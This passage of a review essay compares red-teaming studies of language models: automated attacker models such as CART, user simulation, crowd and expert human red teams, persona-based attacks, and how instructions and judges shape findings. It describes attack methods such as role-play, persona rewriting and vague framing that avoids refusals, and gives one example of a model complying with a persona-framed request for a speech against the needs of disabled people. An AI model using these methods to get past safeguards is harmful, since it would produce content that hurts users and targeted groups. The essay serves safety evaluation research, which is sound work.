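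The results also suggest why repeated runs eventually stop finding new flaws. When one model made several passes at the same flaw, the outcomes were more alike than they would be if the passes were independent, so a model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again. Mixing models helps only if they tend to miss different flaws. Forty passes by all ten models, each with a short security briefing, still missed 11 flaws, nine of them in code written in C.

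All the researchers worked for or with AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and had found the 95 flaws with its own system. The benchmark therefore contains only flaws an AI has already found. No human has checked the judge's decisions, and the scores don't count false alarms. None of the ten models was a specialist in the usual sense, because each received the same general task.

### When one attacker model is much stronger

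Mixing worked in HoF-Bench partly because the leading models were of similar strength. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) report in *CART* that attackers can differ much more in strength. CART is a Microsoft system that uses the result of each test to choose the next. A selection rule picks a kind of risk, favouring kinds that have produced failures while still trying uncertain ones. An attacker model writes the test, the target responds and a judge scores the response. The attacker must also vary features such as the persona, language and format.

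The main experiments compare this process with sending fixed test prompts, so they don't test teams. A further experiment isolates the attacker's role fairly well. Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target and paired each of seven attacker models with each of seven judges, for 49 runs. The attackers were different models with the same instructions and choice of strategies.

With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, 57.8% of tests produced a failure, averaged over the seven judges. The other six attackers averaged between 12.7% and 25.8%. The choice of attacker explained 73.9% of the variation among the 49 runs, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. GPT-5.5 alone accounted for about three quarters of the attacker effect.

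A team with one run from each attacker would therefore succeed on about 25% of its tests, compared with 58% for seven runs of GPT-5.5, the most successful attacker. The mixed team could still find more kinds of failure if GPT-5.5 kept exploiting the same few weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many different failures each attacker found, so we can't tell from their results whether it would.

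The remaining 20.5% of the variation is hard to interpret because each pairing was run only once. Some judges may suit some attackers, since the judge's scores steer later tests, but two runs of the same pairing might also have differed. GPT-5.5's failure rate was 27.7% with Claude as the judge and 77.0% with Gemini. Zhang and colleagues show that its cumulative failure rates barely changed after 225 tests, but a steady average within one run doesn't show that another run would reach the same rate. The Go-Explore results are a reason to check whether repeated runs differ.

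### Steering conversations instead of restarting them

The remaining way to add variety is to keep the same model and change what it does. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) tested this on customer-service agents for airline, retail and telecom companies. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent completed the task correctly. The customer is not trying to attack the agent, but the search problem is similar because many failures appear only after an unusual reply.

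The standard method restarts the conversation many times and relies on chance to vary it. Nakash and colleagues' method, DIVERT, saves the state of the conversation before each of the customer's turns. A language model picks the turn where a different reply would change the agent's behaviour most. It then writes three alternative replies that keep the customer's aim, and DIVERT continues from the one least similar in meaning to the original reply.

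Unlike most others, this experiment compares methods using an equal number of runs. Each task received twelve conversations, either all complete or eight complete and four branches. The tested agent and the simulated customer both used GPT-OSS 120B throughout. The experiment varied the customer's tactics within a conversation, but not its model or persona. The table gives averages over the three kinds of company.

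| Twelve conversations per task | Tasks with at least one failure | Failures per 100,000 words or word fragments written by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| All started afresh | 78 | 13.6 |
| Four branches, with no steering | 75 | 15.1 |
| Four branches, with new replies written to challenge the agent | 80 | 15.8 |
| The same, choosing the least similar reply | 81 | 16.2 |

Branching without steering exposed failures in fewer tasks than restarting did, because branches share the early part of a conversation and so can differ less. Steered branching, which deliberately changes the reply, exposed failures in more tasks than restarting. It also exposed failures in six more tasks than unsteered branching, a comparison that isolates the effect of steering better than the one with restarts.

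The net gain over restarting was three tasks, about 4%. There wasn't much room for a larger gain, because restarts had already exposed failures in 78 tasks and the benchmark has only about 93 for each kind of company on average (278 in total).

DIVERT's advantage is clearer when the budget is small. With one complete conversation and four branches, it exposed failures in 42 airline tasks, using about 750,000 words and word fragments. Eight complete conversations exposed failures in 41 and used about 1.5 million. Branches use less text because they don't repeat the opening of the conversation, so some of the reduction would remain without the steering.

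Nakash and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the customer's aim. A judge model classified 25% of the steered messages as failing to pursue the task's purpose, compared with 28% of the original ones. Steering therefore doesn't seem to have made the customer stray from the task more often, although the simulated customer may have caused some failures under both methods. The count of failing tasks also treats two different mistakes on one task as a single failure, so it doesn't show whether the branches exposed new kinds of mistake in tasks that had already failed under restarts.

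## Whether the make-up of a human red team changes what it finds

Deng and colleagues based their personas on the view that a human tester's background shapes the attacks they write. Background could also change which failures testers find or what they judge to be a failure, and evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. For example, a nurse and a student may word a request quite differently and still expose the same defect, and two people may disagree about whether the same reply is harmful.

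### An early crowd and what it missed

Anthropic ran the best-known early exercise, in which 324 crowdworkers in the United States wrote 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In short conversations, they tried to make an assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The instructions suggested some topics but did not define harm.

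About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of some 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective. A team of 324 people can therefore produce no wider a range of attacks than a much smaller one. An average over such a group, like the 13% that OpenAI apparently compared with GPT-Red's result, is also a poor guide to what its best members can do.

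The way workers were paid narrowed the attacks further. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so they made more per hour by working quickly. Some reused a template that asked for an insult about a given group beginning with a given letter, changing only the group and the letter. Trained attacker models also settle on a narrow set of attacks, for a similar reason.

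Anthropic's own staff attacked the models informally and found successful types of attack that the crowd's data lacked. The main one was role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to play a malevolent character. The data also contained no requests for harmful computer code, although the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a crowd with more domain experts might have tried such requests. The researchers could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept the instructions open-ended to encourage creativity.

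This is good evidence that a different group of people can find different failures, but much weaker evidence of why. The staff knew the models well, had no reason to hurry and were not following the instructions given to the crowdworkers, and nobody recorded how long they spent. Demographic background might have played no part. Of the 324 crowdworkers, 115 answered a survey about themselves, and about four in five of those were white. But Ganguli and colleagues collected the data anonymously, so they could not examine whether age, gender or ethnicity affected anyone's attacks.

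### Assigned tasks and matched attackers

Google DeepMind's researchers designed a later exercise, reported in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), partly to test such effects. They recruited 225 people in the United States to attack one of the company's models, and collected 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. A program generated separate instructions for each conversation, specifying a rule for the model to break, how aggressive the attacker should be and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking for information. The attacker then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also specified a group to target by race, gender or both.

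In the study by Weidinger and colleagues, half of the attacks on each group came from members of that group. The researchers expected these attackers to know more of the stereotypes and hateful language directed at people like them, and so to write more realistic attacks. They did not measure realism, but they compared how often attacks succeeded. Attackers from the targeted group got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for other attackers. Counting breaks of any rule, attackers from the targeted group succeeded in 41% of conversations and other attackers in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

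There is no good evidence here that sharing an identity with the target group makes an attacker more successful. The two sets of attackers could still have found different failures at similar rates, which a success rate would not show. The detailed instructions may also have made the attackers more alike.

The assignments had a clearer effect on which topics people explored. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with Anthropic's, with those from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, and with ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used embeddings to group them by meaning into twenty clusters, which reviewers then named. The table combines some clusters and shows each resulting group's share of the conversations. The last row gives the Gini–Simpson index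 over all twenty clusters, where a higher figure means a more even spread.

| Subject of conversation | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism and bias about race or gender | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Crime, malicious acts, drugs and explosives | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | 0.4% | 3% |
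| General advice and software | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1% | 44% |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

STAR's attackers focused on the areas their instructions specified. Their conversations were spread slightly less evenly over the clusters than those of the other two teams, so they did not cover more ground overall. Weidinger and colleagues judge coverage mostly by looking at a map of the conversations. Their more modest conclusion, that open instructions did not produce broader coverage than detailed ones, is safer. But the three exercises also used different people, models and rules, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

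All three teams almost ignored the subjects in which users most often flagged a problem. Some of those flags probably concerned poor answers rather than dangerous ones, and some involved images, which STAR's attackers could not upload. But the gap is so large that the three teams, though quite different, may all be missing the same failures. Changing who is on the team would not fix this if every team looks only for the harms that red-teamers usually look for.

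Detailed assignments also allow comparisons that unstructured red teaming doesn't. STAR spread its attacks fairly evenly over combinations of race and gender, so Weidinger and colleagues could test whether the model's behaviour towards a combination followed from its behaviour towards each race and gender separately. They found that it did not, since the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, though no single race or gender stood out. The even spread depended on recruitment, and the researchers recruited too few non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, so the make-up of the team limited which groups the results could cover.

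### Who decides what counts as a failure

People's backgrounds had their clearest effect on how they judged conversations. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their rating. Normally both belonged to the group the attack targeted, but Weidinger and colleagues also collected ratings from people outside it.

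| Rule | Members of the group who saw a violation | Other people who saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% |

The differences were statistically significant for hate speech and for the two rules together, but not for stereotypes. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders on both rules together, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) If the hate speech rates held over 1,000 conversations, a panel from the targeted group would report 500 failures and a panel of outsiders would report 410, with no new attacks written.

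The comparison is weakened by the fact that only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both members and outsiders, so they mostly rated different conversations. The written explanations still support the result, and suggest that members and outsiders noticed different things. Members more often objected when the model alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said, and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

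Disagreement was common among all judges. STAR's judges scored 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of their attacks again, and the reviewers and the original attackers scored 0.32 on a similar measure. This rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Lack of expertise was part of the problem. For example, a crowdworker who gets a model to explain how to make a drug may not know whether the explanation is correct. In STAR, medical professionals judged the medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs.

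When two of STAR's judges gave ratings at least two points apart, a third read the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating. This often exposed a question that the rules had left open, such as whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it. A majority vote would have settled the case without revealing the question. But judging took 1,622 hours of people's time, slightly more than attacking did.

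More careful judging can correct a judge model's mistakes, but it can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because both judges may have understood the reply. A developer has to decide whose view should count before comparing teams. Otherwise, a team may seem to have found more failures only because its own members did the judging.

### What the instructions change

STAR's results suggest that a team's instructions may matter more than its membership. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods, and finds thirteen ways in which the instructions or set-up differed. Instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and from no definition of harm to a detailed one. Human attackers had between thirty minutes and two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for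 the same harm may have almost none of these features in common, so a difference in their findings can't safely be attributed to who the attackers were.

The review also found that instructions for human testers name a particular domain, such as medicine, and set limits on what testers may do more often than instructions for models do. Models are usually asked for harm in general and are often told to ignore ethical limits.

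Feffer and colleagues then varied the instructions while keeping the attacker the same. They took five texts written for real human exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite each for three domains of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the three levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an emphasis on making one particular poison.

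The open model GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them using an existing method. Five open models served as targets, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged their replies. Removing faulty responses left 20,812 results. The table shows the share of attacks that worked.

| Domain | Domain only | Narrower type of harm | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
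| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

A narrower brief usually lowered the success rate, but for psychological harm the most specific brief had the highest rate. The effect also depended on the target. Against GLM-5.2, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the general brief to about 5% with either narrower one. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm made the model refuse, while vaguer requests avoided refusal.

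The experiment can't fully separate the level of detail from the choice of harm, because each domain had only one example of a specific harm. Developers guard against a famous poison with particular care, so a different example might have reversed the result. The significance tests also treat the results as largely independent, although they come from only 45 sets of instructions, so differences of one or two points are less certain than the tests imply.

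Success rates also varied with other features of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the original text included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when it didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the text defined harm and 18.7% when it didn't. But these comparisons rest on only five original texts, which also differed in many other respects. Attacks succeeded more often with short and long instructions than with medium ones. The general pattern held when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks, and again when one was the target.

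The domain named in the brief mattered almost as much as the target. A typical change of domain multiplied the odds of an attacker's success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. By one measure, though, the instructions' level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't show the absence of harms it never asked anyone to look for. That is a fair account of what a narrow brief hides, but their experiment measures this only partly, because it counts successes rather than distinct failures. All the successes under the poison brief could concern the same poison, while those under the general brief could be spread over many dangers. The general brief, however, might never lead an attacker to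 ask about that poison.

The study also leaves open how people would respond. A model may follow a brief more literally than an experienced tester would, and Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for research with human participants. Weidinger and colleagues, who worked with people, warn that detailed instructions may stop experts from using what they know. They suggest offering such instructions as a starting point, not a requirement.

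### What people did with personas

Personas can also guide people. In 2026 Deng and colleagues built a version of PersonaTeaming in which a person writes the persona and a language model rewrites harmful requests to suit it. The person can then edit the results or ask for suggestions. Eleven people who test generative AI for a living tried it. They first spent about ten minutes rewriting three requests by hand, then ten minutes using Rainbow Teaming's list of harms and attack styles, then half an hour using personas.

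Ten of the eleven wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies, a profession or the place where they grew up. When they invented someone else, they focused on skills, such as a spy who had lived in Germany and Russia and spoke three languages. These two kinds of persona resemble the "ordinary user" and "expert" personas in Deng and colleagues' automated experiments, where the expert personas had higher success rates.

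Participants were also more willing to push towards harmful content when writing as an invented character than as themselves. One said that writing in the first person "felt too close and I kept pulling back". This differs from the effect that personas are supposed to have on a model, because the character doesn't need to add any knowledge. It gives the tester some distance from unpleasant material, which Deng and colleagues suggest could also protect testers' wellbeing.

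All the participants said that the system took their personas in directions they would not have thought of. One wrote about being a product designer, and the system turned a request into a complaint about time wasted on accessibility that asked for help writing a speech against the needs of disabled people, and the model complied. Others used the suggestions only as starting points for their own ideas. One participant saw a suggestion about technical skill and wrote instead about a researcher under pressure to finish a job, which also worked.

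It is harder to say whether personas helped people find more failures. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, with personas last, so they had already practised by then. They also had three times as long with personas as with either of the other methods. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the problem of order but don't report how often attacks succeeded in each session. The participants came from the researchers' own professional network.

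Deng and colleagues do report that participants who edited more of the rewritten prompts had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), and that those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no successes, though elsewhere the paper describes a successful attack by the same person. Writing personas took time that people could have spent editing, and each edit was another chance to succeed, so the figures may reflect how many attempts people made. With eleven participants, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94. Deng and colleagues also chose to report the relationship between editing and success because it was the one that held up in their data, and they present it as a hypothesis for larger studies.

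### The objection that personas are stereotypes

A model that writes as a member of some group may only be repeating what other people say about that group. If so, ten personas give a developer one model's idea of ten kinds of people rather than ten points of view. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which personas led models to behave in stereotyped or biased ways, and they concede that their own system's personas "can at times be fairly stereotypical". A participant in their study said that most of the attacks sounded as if an outsider describing the group had written them, not a member of it.

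The results from STAR suggest that such a persona might miss indirect allusions and flattering stereotypes, which members of a group were quicker to notice than outsiders. An attacker that writes like an outsider may rarely set up conversations in which these would appear, and a judge model that rates conversations like an outsider may overlook them when they do.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An attack doesn't have to be authentic to expose a weakness the developer needs to fix, such as a model producing dangerous instructions in response to a caricature. One participant said they would never say some of the rewritten prompts, but that the prompts were still plausible and useful for breaking the model.

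The objection is much more serious for the other use Deng and colleagues propose, checking whether a model treats different groups of people equally well. A test with a stereotyped pensioner shows how the model treats the stereotype. Real pensioners may write nothing like it, and the model may treat them better or worse. A model could also pass such a test yet fail real users whose way of writing nobody thought to imitate.

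Deng and colleagues also see a danger that testers will treat marginalised identities as convenient tools for attack. They respond that a persona's identity is part of the test setup, and they do not mean it as a claim about who attacks AI systems. They advise developers to base personas on people's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, rather than on supposed traits of a group. They also recommend checking which groups a collection of personas leaves out and, when the stakes are high, asking people from the groups concerned to review or help write personas.

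Real members of a group may not always do better than personas, however. In STAR, they were no more successful than outsiders as attackers and differed from them mainly as judges. A developer who can recruit only a few people from an affected group might therefore learn more by asking them to judge replies, including replies to model-written attacks, than by asking them to write attacks.

### Professional background and the workplace

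Professional training may matter as well as identity. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of attack prompts. Twenty described red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and judged their work by success rate, coverage and variety. The other two saw it as detecting harmful content, and measured results against labels fixed in advance. The search approach can find failures that nobody has named yet, while the detection approach is better suited to measuring known ones.

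Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training, linking the search approach to reinforcement learning and the detection approach to research on language. Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. Fourteen of the 22 participants listed language models or language processing as their expertise, so at least twelve of those fourteen took the search approach. All the participants had a background in computer science and fifteen were doctoral students, so the sample was also too uniform to show what other professions would bring. This uniformity may have limited the failures they could find, because nineteen of the 22 had worked only with single prompts. They would have largely missed failures that build up over a conversation, like those STAR's attackers had sixteen turns to produce.

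An employer can also limit what a varied team contributes. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who work on red-teaming or closely related tasks. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews pointed to organisations that marginalised vulnerable red-teamers and did little to study their users. Subtler risks to vulnerable users often went unseen until after release. Ren and colleagues did not compare these organisations with any that had more varied teams, so their study can't show that hiring differently would have revealed the risks sooner. It suggests that hiring a more varied team would achieve little if the organisation ignored what the testers reported.

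### Comparing teams at equal effort

None of these studies compares a mixed team with a uniform one, or domain experts with generalists, while giving both the same time and instructions. STAR's comparison of matched and unmatched attackers comes closest, but it concerns individuals and counts successes. The value of a mixed team depends on overlap, because the number of different failures that two people find is

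|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where A and B are the sets of failures that each person finds. As an invented example, suppose that every tester finds ten failures. Two testers with similar backgrounds have six in common, so they find fourteen between them, while two with different backgrounds have four in common and find sixteen. If the second tester in the mixed pair is less skilled, and finds seven failures of which three are shared, the mixed pair also finds fourteen and its advantage has gone. A study would therefore have to measure both skill and overlap.

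Researchers could have a large and varied pool of people attack the same model individually, with the same instructions and for the same time. Instead of recruiting a new team for every comparison, they could then draw many small teams from this pool, some mixed and some uniform, and count the different failures that each team's members found. They would need more than one pair of teams, because Ganguli and colleagues' workers differed so much that one or two exceptional people could decide the outcome. The same panel would have to judge every team's conversations, and if the attacks concerned hate speech, the panel would need to include members of the groups that such speech targets.
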